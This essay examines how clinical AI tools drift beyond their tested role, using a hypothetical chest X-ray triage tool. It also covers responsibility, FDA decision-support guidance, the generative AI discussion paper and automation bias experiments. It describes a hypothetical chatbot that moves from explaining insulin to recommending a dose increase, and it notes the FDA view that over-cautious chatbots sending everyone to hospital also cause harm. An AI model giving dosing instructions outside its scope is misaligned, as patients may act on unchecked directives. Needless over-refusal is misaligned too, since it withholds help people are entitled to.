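# When an AI Tool's Role and a Clinician's Responsibility Do Not Match

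## The AI tool's task and the clinician's duties

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to sort medical images, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and treatments, and write parts of the patient's record. On paper, most of these tools leave the decision to a licensed clinician, who usually remains answerable for the result. This arrangement works as long as the tool does the job its maker tested it for and the clinician can catch its mistakes. Patients can be harmed when a tool ends up deciding questions nobody tested it on, or when a clinician is held responsible for an output he or she could not check.

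### A chest X-ray tool and its use at night

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI tool for chest X-rays. The software checks each image for a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung, partly or wholly collapsing it) and a pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). If it finds signs of either, it flags the scan in the worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick the next image to read. A radiologist still reads every scan, and the flag only changes the order.

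The tool closely resembles a real one. In August 2023 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE for prioritising adult chest X-rays. The clearance does not cover basing clinical decisions on the software's results alone, and the maker's summary adds that the software is not for ruling out pneumothorax or pleural effusion. Qure.ai tested it on 613 American scans that three experienced chest radiologists had also judged. The software flagged 190 of the 201 scans with a pneumothorax and 15 of the 412 without one.

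Reordering a queue can make detection much faster. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which an AI tool for bleeding inside the skull cut the median time to detection from 512 minutes to 19.

The invented hospital has no radiologist on site at night, so X-rays wait until morning. The emergency doctors can see the worklist, and they notice that unflagged scans nearly always turn out to be clear. Some of them begin to send patients home because their scans have no flag, before anyone from radiology has looked. Nobody makes this a policy. After a few months, staff in the department take "no flag" to mean "no pneumothorax", and some take it to mean "normal X-ray".

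A doctor who takes a missing flag to mean there is no pneumothorax will usually be right. Suppose the department takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and 200 of them show a pneumothorax. At the accuracy Qure.ai reported, about 9,450 scans would go unflagged and about 11 of those would show a pneumothorax, so the doctor would be right more than 99.8% of the time. Taking a missing flag to mean the X-ray is normal is much less reliable, because the software does not check for pneumonia or tumours.

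The FDA raised a similar concern about stroke care in a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). It reminded them that software for spotting a blocked major artery in the brain only prioritises scans, and that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage. The agency wrote because information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know this, and it warned that misdiagnosis, injury and death could result. The letter gives no count of misused scans or injured patients, so it makes the invented case plausible but doesn't show how common such cases are.

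### The steps of a clinical decision

Between the patient's arrival and the end of the episode, several people do separable pieces of work. Who answers for each piece varies with the country and the hospital, but a typical division looks like this:

| Step | In the chest X-ray case | Who normally answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | A nurse records vital signs; the emergency doctor examines the patient and orders an X-ray; a radiographer takes it | Each for their own part, and the doctor for ordering the right test |
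| Interpreting | A radiologist reads the image and writes a report; at night the emergency doctor may look first | The radiologist for the report, the emergency doctor for relying on a first look |
| Diagnosing | The emergency doctor combines the image with the symptoms and the examination | The emergency doctor |
| Choosing treatment | Doctor and patient weigh a chest drain, observation or going home | The emergency doctor, with the patient's consent |
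| Acting | The team inserts the drain, or the doctor discharges the patient | Whoever acts, and the doctor who gave the order |
| Following up | Someone compares the radiologist's morning report with the night's decisions and calls patients back | The emergency department, though often no single named person |

The tool's task falls within one row of this table, interpreting, and affects only the timing of that step. The department has come to rely on the flag for diagnosis, treatment and discharge as well. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) take from the physician-philosopher Edmund Pellegrino three questions that a clinician has to answer in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. A missing flag is relevant to only a small part of the first question, but the emergency department now uses it to settle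 the third.

The tool's output is also a judgement about a single moment. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) points out that doctors manage a patient's course over time, while much medical AI makes isolated predictions. In its example, one patient is getting worse and another is recovering, but their data happen to match at a given hour. A model that uses only that hour's data will give both the same prediction, although one could go home and the other will soon need critical care. Similarly, a small pneumothorax may be harmless when the X-ray is taken but larger by the next morning.

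### Task, authority, control and responsibility

A tool's *stated task* is what its maker has labelled and tested it to do, for which patients and users, and in what setting. Regulators call this its "intended use". The chest X-ray tool's stated task is to put urgent adult scans first for people qualified to read them. *Authority* is the power to settle a question in practice, regardless of the label or the hospital's policy. Neither its label nor the hospital's policy gives the tool any say over discharges, but at two in the morning it has a good deal of authority over them.

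*Control* is the ability to understand, check and change an outcome before it reaches the patient. The emergency doctor has some control because he can open the image and look for himself. But a faint pneumothorax is easy to miss, and the software does not help him find it. Under the US rules for this class of software, set out in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), a triage tool does not mark or highlight any location in the image. This matters little to a radiologist who will read the whole film anyway, but a doctor who uses the flag as a diagnosis can check it only against his own reading.

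*Professional responsibility* means the duties a licensed clinician has to a patient, for which colleagues, regulators and courts can hold the clinician accountable. Using the tool does not change the doctor's professional responsibility for the discharge.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a thirty-year-old man comes in with chest pain. His X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but the software does not flag it, and the doctor sends him home, where he collapses. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things here. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, divides responsibility into role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, a division that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about military teams, reproduces a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, with a plain question for each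 sense.

One sense of responsibility is causal. The missing flag, the discharge and the lack of a radiologist at night all helped cause the collapse. Software can be responsible in this sense, as a storm can.

Another question is whose duty it was to act. Duties exist before anything goes wrong. The emergency doctor has a duty to care for the patient, the radiologist to provide a report, and the hospital to give both of them a workable system. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the software's developers also have a duty of care toward the patients clinicians will use it on.

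Being answerable means having to explain what happened and perhaps deserving blame for it. The literature usually classes this as moral responsibility. *What's my role?* distinguishes holding someone to account from judging that the person contributed voluntarily. The night doctor clearly has to account for the discharge, but if the hospital put the flags on his screen and never told him what they were for, it is less clear how voluntary his part in the missed pneumothorax was.

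Legal liability, finally, is about who must pay compensation or face punishment, and negligence law has its own tests for that.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Causing an outcome is generally necessary for moral blame but not sufficient, and an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it. Several people can also be responsible at once. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) notes that in German hospitals, responsibility for a poor outcome may fall on the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them, depending on the contracts.

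The tool can cause an outcome but cannot be responsible for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) assumes that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that such systems cannot be morally responsible because they do not understand moral norms, act consciously or take responsibility on themselves. Some philosophers prefer to call them "quasi-moral" agents. Bleher and Braun reply that even if these philosophers are right, giving the machine a moral status does not settle whom to hold responsible when a patient is harmed.

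### What a tool can do in a decision

Tools differ in how much of the decision they leave to the clinician. Roughly in order of how little they leave:

- Informing: the software marks a spot on an image or describes a finding, and the clinician works out what it means.
- Prioritising: the software changes the order in which clinicians see cases, as the chest X-ray tool does.
- Recommending: the software proposes a diagnosis or a treatment. Bleher and Braun discuss a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, which learns from doctors' past decisions and scores radiation, drug treatment and surgery for the patient at hand.
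- Acting under supervision: the software drafts an X-ray report or adjusts a dose, and a clinician approves the step or can stop it.
- Acting alone: the output takes effect without a clinician deciding the individual case. This is autonomous AI.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Sokol and colleagues call the name a misnomer for most of these tools, which they say rarely help a doctor to reason and instead present ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctor's own. If they are right, a tool's official role is a poor guide to what it actually does.

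The US imaging rules treat several of these roles as different products and require different proof for each. For triage software, the eCFR requires evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review. For software that helps detect and diagnose disease, the maker must show that clinicians read images better with it than without it. A tool that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist is also not for triage. The maker of a triage tool may therefore have excellent evidence about its effect on the reading queue but none about what happens when a doctor relies on the result to make a diagnosis. The FDA's *Product Classification* limits the output of triage software's image analysis to triage and notification.

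Ruling out disease would be a different task. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* treats it as a separate way of saving time, in which the software reliably identifies normal X-rays and no radiologist needs to look at them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives reported abnormality rates between 1% and 20%, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal films. But software that removes scans from human view is acting alone, and the night staff are in effect using a prioritising tool in that role until morning.

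It also matters how closely the software is integrated with the hospital's systems. The simplest software takes the data it receives and offers a statement for the clinician to consider. More integrated software requests and collects patient data itself, shows the clinician a result, and also writes that result into the electronic health record. The clinician who reads the result on screen knows where it came from, but a ward doctor or family doctor who later reads it in the record may take it for a colleague's finding. If the chest X-ray tool wrote "no pneumothorax detected" into the notes, the emergency department's shortcut would spread to people who had never seen the worklist.

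### Four mismatches

A mismatch occurs when the authority a tool has in practice differs from its stated task, or from the responsibility and control of the people answerable for the result. There are four kinds of mismatch, which can occur separately, though the invented hospital has all of them.

The tool may be used for more than its maker tested it for. Here it is used to rule out disease, when it should only set the order in which films are read. This kind of overreach can happen even when clinicians stay fully in charge. For example, if the hospital ran the software on children and a radiologist read every film immediately, the tool would be outside its stated task but would not decide any diagnosis.

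A clinician may be held responsible for something he or she cannot check. The doctor who signs the discharge cannot know why the software left this scan unflagged. A tool that stays within its stated task can put a clinician in the same position, as the tumour board's scores might. Responsibility without control is common and need not be unjust. Bleher and Braun cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who notes that pet owners are held responsible for damage that they could neither foresee nor directly prevent. But a dog's owner chose the dog and can keep it on a lead, whereas the night doctor did not choose the software. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* concludes that clinicians will probably carry an unjust share of the moral burden unless they and the developers agree how to divide it before anyone uses the system.

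In other cases, nobody is responsible for an output. In the morning the radiologist reaches the man's film, sees the pneumothorax and files a report, assuming that the emergency team has him in a bed. The night doctor has gone home, and the day team has no reason to look up a patient who has already left. According to Innolitics's published copy of the label for another triage tool, AIMI-Triage, notified radiologists are responsible for evaluating the patient before they make decisions about care. This covers flagged scans, but the software notifies nobody when it raises no flag.

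Lastly, authority may shift to the tool while the duty stays with the clinician. The doctor still had the duty to decide whether the man was fit to go home, but in practice the missing flag determined the decision. The doctor might have seen the collapsed lung if he had opened the image, but he had stopped opening unflagged images.

### From hazard to harm

A mismatch is a hazard, but it causes harm only when it lets an error affect a patient. For the man with chest pain to be harmed, the software had to miss the pneumothorax, everyone else had to miss it before he left, and the delay had to matter. Of the 11 or so misses in a year, some would happen in the daytime, when a radiologist reads the film soon afterwards. A careful doctor would spot others on the screen, and some small pneumothoraces heal without treatment. The department could therefore go a year or more without harming anyone.

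The mismatch changes how much harm each error can do. When the AI tool's flag only sets the order in which radiologists read images, a radiologist still finds a missed pneumothorax, but later. If staff instead use the flag to decide who goes home, the same software, with the same accuracy, can lead them to discharge a patient with a collapsed lung. Until that happens, they see thousands of unflagged patients who were fine.

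## How a tool's use outgrows its stated task

The emergency department's night-time use of its chest X-ray tool is an example of *scope drift*, the gradual spread of a tool's use to questions, patients or settings outside its stated task. Scope drift can happen without any change to the software, which makes it hard for regulators to prevent, because they mostly examine a tool before anyone has formed habits around it.

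### How a maker fixes the stated task

Most of the stated task is in the label, meaning the instructions and other written material that come with the product. Testing provides evidence that the tool can do that task. Qure.ai's accuracy figures come from American scans, so they are good evidence about similar patients and X-ray machines, but weak evidence about a children's ward. The input data also matter, because a model that expects this morning's kidney test may give a poor answer when the newest one in the record is a year old.

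The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in full in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists what a clinician should know about a tool. It recommends that the software or its label name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how to obtain them and how good they must be. It also recommends that makers describe the data behind the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients resemble the ones in it, and give the test results, including any groups for whom performance is untested or varies a lot. The guidance is not binding and covers only one class of software, but its list fairly describes what a stated task consists of.

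None of this stops anyone from using the tool differently. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a purpose not on its label. A maker can build in some limits, such as having the software reject scans from patients under 18, but the chest X-ray tool cannot detect that an emergency doctor is looking at a worklist meant for radiologists.

### The four criteria for unregulated decision support

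How closely anyone checks a stated task depends first on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that definition. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | An example that fits | An example the FDA treats as a device |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals from lab instruments, or patterns from sensors | Software that uses a single potassium result from the record | Software that interprets a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings |
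| It works with medical information about the patient, or with sources such as guidelines | Software that uses test results and discharge summaries | A heart-risk score that also uses genetic variants of no established relevance |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, shown to a doctor | Similar recommendations shown to a patient or a carer |
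| It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Options for kidney failure drawn from practice guidelines, with the inputs named | A prediction that a patient will have a cardiovascular event within 24 hours |

The chest X-ray tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, even if its output is modest. The FDA can treat two versions of nearly the same product differently. Under the guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If the same software measured the abnormality on the image itself, the agency would regulate it.

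If software remains a device, the FDA often reviews its stated task before sale, though even this could change. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) responds to a petition to exempt two kinds of radiology software from premarket notification, in which a maker tells the FDA about a product before selling it. One kind helps detect or diagnose disease, and the other is triage software like the tool in the example.

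For exempt software, the clinician's review takes the place of the FDA's, which is why the fourth criterion matters so much. The FDA interprets this criterion to mean that the clinician must be able to understand the inputs, see what is missing for the particular patient, and have time to think. It therefore does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. It says urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

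But the criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases. Otherwise, a maker can largely meet the criterion with clear documentation, and nobody has to confirm that clinicians on a busy ward read it. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it removes the safeguard that justified the exemption, but the software probably still qualifies for it.

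### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published a revision of its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision with another version on 29 January.

Under the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation fell outside the exemption, so makers had a reason to show a list even when only one item made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

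Lawyers disagree about how to describe this change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats it as a change of course that lets such software count as a non-device. Another firm, Covington (2026), points out that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and is only declining to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's reading. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so developers will initially judge this for themselves.

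The change probably gives the tool somewhat more authority, because a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of four only has to agree with the tool's choice rather than make one. Still, adding three poor options to the list would not have made anyone think harder, and Covington says the old rule was difficult to reconcile with good clinical practice.

The FDA also changed how it treats software for urgent decisions. In 2022 it treated time-critical software as failing the criterion about recommendations. It now places the restriction mainly under the criterion about independent review, because a hurried clinician cannot check the basis of the advice. The restriction fits better there, but Covington expects no practical difference, and the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review found at least one place where the wording still applies the old reasoning. Cooley objects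 that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute.

The guidance does not directly address AI. Covington notes that it leaves open how the FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians and contains no new policy on symptom checkers or other tools for patients.

### From setting the order to making the diagnosis

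Scope drift can happen in several ways. Here, the night staff read a priority as a diagnosis. The average accuracy of their shortcut makes it look safer than it is, because a missing flag is least reliable for the patients most likely to have a pneumothorax. Across all of the department's X-rays, about 1 in 860 unflagged scans contains a missed pneumothorax, but that includes people who had an X-ray for a cough or before an operation. If one in five patients with sudden, one-sided chest pain has a pneumothorax, and the software is as accurate for them as it was in Qure.ai's test, about 1 in 70 of their unflagged scans contains a missed pneumothorax.

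Newer tools shorten the step from sorting to diagnosing. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft preliminary chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 the FDA gave both a Breakthrough Device designation, which is meant to ease development and review but does not permit sale. At a hospital with no radiologist at night, an unreviewed preliminary report would look much like a finished one to a tired doctor.

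### Untested patients and missing inputs

Drift can also happen when the question stays the same and the patients change. A hospital might connect its children's clinic to the worklist because the scanner is already on the network, even though the tool's stated task covers only adults. If the tool caught 80% of pneumothoraces in some group that the maker never tested, it would miss 40 in 200, compared with about 11 at the accuracy Qure.ai reported. The worklist would look the same in both cases, so the hospital would notice the extra misses only by comparing the tool's results with radiologists' reports for that group.

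Missing inputs can take a tool outside its stated task even when the right doctor uses it on the right patient. The antibiotic software in the FDA's example needs a record of which antibiotics the patient has already had. If another hospital prescribed the last course and its records are not connected, the software may recommend a drug that has just failed. This is why the FDA wants the output to flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data to the clinician. But the software can only flag a gap it detects, and an empty antibiotic history looks the same whether the patient took none or the record is incomplete.

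Inputs also go out of date. A morning potassium level may be wrong by evening, and a recommendation can be based on a guideline that a medical society has since revised.

The software can also change. Many generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the problem of a supplier changing its model without the device maker asking for it. The product then keeps its label and test results, even though those results came from the earlier version of the model.

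### A chatbot that begins to direct

In a conversation, a tool's use can drift from its stated task within minutes. A woman with diabetes asks a general chatbot what long-acting insulin does, and it explains. She mentions that her glucose has been high every morning this week, and it explains what can cause that. Then she asks whether two extra units would help, and it tells her that many people in her position would increase the dose by two units. She has gone from reading about insulin to receiving a dosing instruction, but no single message seems to mark the change.

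In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency believes open-ended inputs and variable outputs make a product's intended use harder to confine. The agency is therefore considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations, since one that starts by giving information can end by directing action.

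The woman's chatbot probably has no medical label for her use to depart from. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes a near-exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. A general chatbot has no such protocol, and no maker has stated which patients it is for or what information about them it needs before it discusses a dose.

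### Whether disclaimers help

Makers often try to prevent drift with a disclaimer such as "for decision support only" or "talk to your doctor". According to Innolitics, the FDA says in the discussion paper that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output any less directive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, agrees in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but also asks the agency for positive criteria.

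Both judge what the output amounts to without measuring what people do after reading the disclaimer. A direct test would give two groups the same advice, one with the warning and one without, and compare how often each group acted on the advice without checking it. The FDA's 2022 letter responded to signs that providers might not know the labelled limits of stroke software. It is weaker evidence than such a test would provide, but it comes from real use.

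Fixed warnings are also unlikely to help much. A banner reading "not for diagnosis" would appear beside every scan that the chest X-ray tool leaves unflagged, so it would not show a doctor which few to worry about. After a few weeks, most people would stop seeing it. A notice that appears only when a particular case has a problem, such as "no previous antibiotic record found", gives the clinician something to act on. The fixed disclaimer may still matter in a dispute over who was at fault, which is perhaps one reason makers like it.

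### The FDA's two axes of risk

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper that contains 26 questions. The FDA took comments on it until 19 October 2026. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in how it regulates these products.

The central idea of *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which Lenz divides into four levels: giving non-directive information, directing someone toward an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in an existing international standard for device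 risk.

The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes interact. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software takes no action itself. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake in the stroke treatment could do far more damage. The agency counts too much caution as an error as well as too little, so a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

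The FDA wrote the grid for generative AI, but its axes apply just as well to the chest X-ray tool, even if the tool uses no generative AI. When used as labeled, the tool sits near the low end of the activity axis. If it misses a pneumothorax, the X-ray is read later. The consequences of that delay are usually moderate but could be grave for a patient who is deteriorating.

After the drift, doctors treat a missing flag as advice to send the patient home, which puts the tool at least at the action-directing level. If a doctor discharges patients without opening the image or considering anything else, the tool is close to autonomous in practice until the radiologist arrives. A wrong output can now send a patient home untreated, so the tool has moved up both axes even though its code has not changed.

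A reviewer who placed the tool on the grid before sale would have had no reason to put it there, because a tool's position depends on how people use it, and a maker's application mostly describes how they are supposed to use it.

### Testing software as if it were a clinician

Conventional device testing runs the software on a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that generative AI may accept too many possible inputs for this to be practical. Medical schools and licensing boards have the same difficulty with doctors, so they examine knowledge and judgement, then watch the doctor in supervised practice. In its discussion paper, the FDA is also considering a similar approach for software.

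The first stage would be benchmarking, which tests the finished product away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might examine, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. One element that directly concerns drift is whether the product stays within its scope over a long conversation or when a user tries to push it outside that scope. Refusing too many requests would also count as a failure.

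Clinical confirmation would follow, by one or more of five methods:

- running the software on past cases
- running it alongside real care with its output hidden, known as shadow deployment
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The riskier the product's place on the grid, the more evidence the FDA might want.

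Shadow deployment cannot reveal scope drift, because the staff never see the output and so cannot come to depend on it. Tests on past cases have the same limitation. A prospective study could reveal it, but only if researchers watched what the staff did with the output and stayed long enough for a shortcut to develop.

Monitoring after sale looks more promising, and the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. The proposed monitoring would include repeating the benchmarks, checking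 for falling performance and having clinicians review samples of outputs. In the invented hospital, all of these checks could come back normal because the software is working as well as it ever did, so somebody would have to look at the discharges to find the problem.

### Objections to the discussion paper

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but thinks that manufacturers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on them. Two companies could describe similar products differently and face different demands. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries between categories would lead makers to design around them and focus less on the actual risk. Scope drift makes this worry more serious, because a maker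 that words a product's intended use to stay just below a boundary can expect some customers to cross it.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks and identify where a system is unreliable. This seems right for a narrow tool, and clinicians would benefit from knowing its limits. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because users will bring it tasks that nobody listed. The Chamber also argues that a tool is not riskier merely because patients use it, and that the risk depends on whether a safeguard comes between the output and the decision. The FDA is concerned that patients may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. A patient at home often has no safeguard other than their own judgment, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

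Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, which they say the companies are best equipped to evaluate. The argument is strong for faults in the software, but weaker where a hospital's own staffing has turned a triage tool into a diagnostic one.

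Other critics say the paper does not address basic matters. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Lenz thinks the testing scheme is largely ordinary verification and validation under new names. She would have started with how a maker should specify what a generative product must do, because the pass mark for any test depends on that specification.

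Lawyers also disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under current law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers. Congress may change the FDA's jurisdiction anyway. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology.

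### Evidence of harm

Direct evidence that use outside the stated task harms patients is thin. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most relevant count. It examined 266 reports about machine-learning devices that reached the FDA's public database of device problems between 2015 and October 2021, and separated faults in the device from problems in how people used it. Device problems made up 93% of the reports and use problems 7%, or about 19 reports. About 16% of all reports described actual harm. Use problems were roughly four times as likely as device problems to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% CI 2.5 to 7).

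The fourfold difference fits the idea that a working tool in the wrong role can be more dangerous than a faulty one in the right role, but it may also reflect how events get reported. Makers have to report many malfunctions whether or not anyone was hurt, while a misuse may come to light only because a patient was injured. The category also includes more than scope drift, since a person can make a mistake with a tool while using it for its stated purpose. Lyell and colleagues found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, which suggests that missing and poor inputs deserve at least as much attention as misread flags.

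These reports cannot give a rate. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but clinicians and patients report voluntarily, and the database does not record how many times people used each device without trouble. A report also does not prove that the device caused the injury. The number of devices has grown quickly since the period these reports cover. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's press release about a peer-reviewed count, gives 1,430 authorisation records up to December 2025, including 331 from 2025.

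Scope drift is especially likely to go unreported. If the man with the collapsed lung comes back by ambulance, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis. The software performed within its published accuracy, so nobody has an obvious reason to report a device problem. Exempt decision support is not legally a device, so its makers have no duty to send device reports.

The parties also disagree about who should monitor these tools. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules. A hospital could check its own night shift without waiting for them by comparing when each unflagged patient left with when anyone first opened the scan.

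## Why clinicians defer to AI advice

The emergency doctors in the invented hospital came to trust the absence of a flag because it was nearly always correct. This is automation bias, which includes trusting a tool when it gives no warning as well as when it gives advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision support. Experiments show fairly clearly that wrong AI advice can lead doctors to give up correct answers. Doctors also rejected correct advice, and in at least one study they did this more often than they gave up correct answers.

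### How advice gains authority

Suppose the hospital adds a language-model assistant that reads the triage nurse's notes and suggests a diagnosis. A 58-year-old woman arrives short of breath with a slight fever. The assistant suggests pneumonia, but she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in her lung.

The AI's suggestion of pneumonia is on the screen before the doctor has met the patient, so he starts from that diagnosis and adjusts from there. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of anchoring even in practising doctors, who tended to defer more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

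The suggestion also narrows what he looks for. He asks about cough and phlegm, but not about a swollen calf or a recent long flight. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites researchers who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information. Her X-ray then shows a hazy patch at the base of one lung, which either condition can cause, but he is only thinking about one.

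Agreeing is also less work. He can accept the diagnosis of pneumonia, order antibiotics and move on, whereas doubting it means thinking of an alternative, arranging a scan and perhaps explaining himself to the radiologist. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI security auditors, cites a systematic review of clinical decision support, which found that how the software presents bad advice and how much effort users put into verifying it both influence whether they follow it.

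Finally, the advice looks endorsed, because the hospital bought the assistant and built it into the record system. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that validation and approval give a system perceived authority, and that automation bias is most dangerous when staff are also short of time and the task is demanding. This is plausible, but Gitau reports no experiment. An older study by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), tested a similar claim. People wrote all of the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy under either label. The AI label may therefore add little authority by itself, though a regulator's clearance or a hospital policy might add more.

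### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool did not flag

If the doctor treats the woman for pneumonia because the assistant suggested it, he makes an *error of commission*, which means following incorrect advice. The doctor who sent home the man with a pneumothorax made an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem that the aid did not flag.

Errors of omission are probably harder to catch than wrong suggestions, which a doctor can at least test against the patient. When the tool fails to flag a problem, the doctor has nothing to test, and the case looks the same as the thousands that didn't need a flag.

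Recent experiments have paid less attention to errors of omission. Some of the evidence on them comes from computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without the software. The newer trials mostly use language models that offer an answer to every case, so they mainly measure errors of commission and are better evidence about the assistant than about the chest X-ray tool. But a language model can also cause omissions, for instance by leaving the right diagnosis off its list of possibilities.

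### The mammography experiment and other early studies

In an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

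*Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

These drops don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with no suggestions, because every reading came with advice. Some of the mammograms may have been hard to rate without it. The gap between results with correct and wrong advice therefore includes both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

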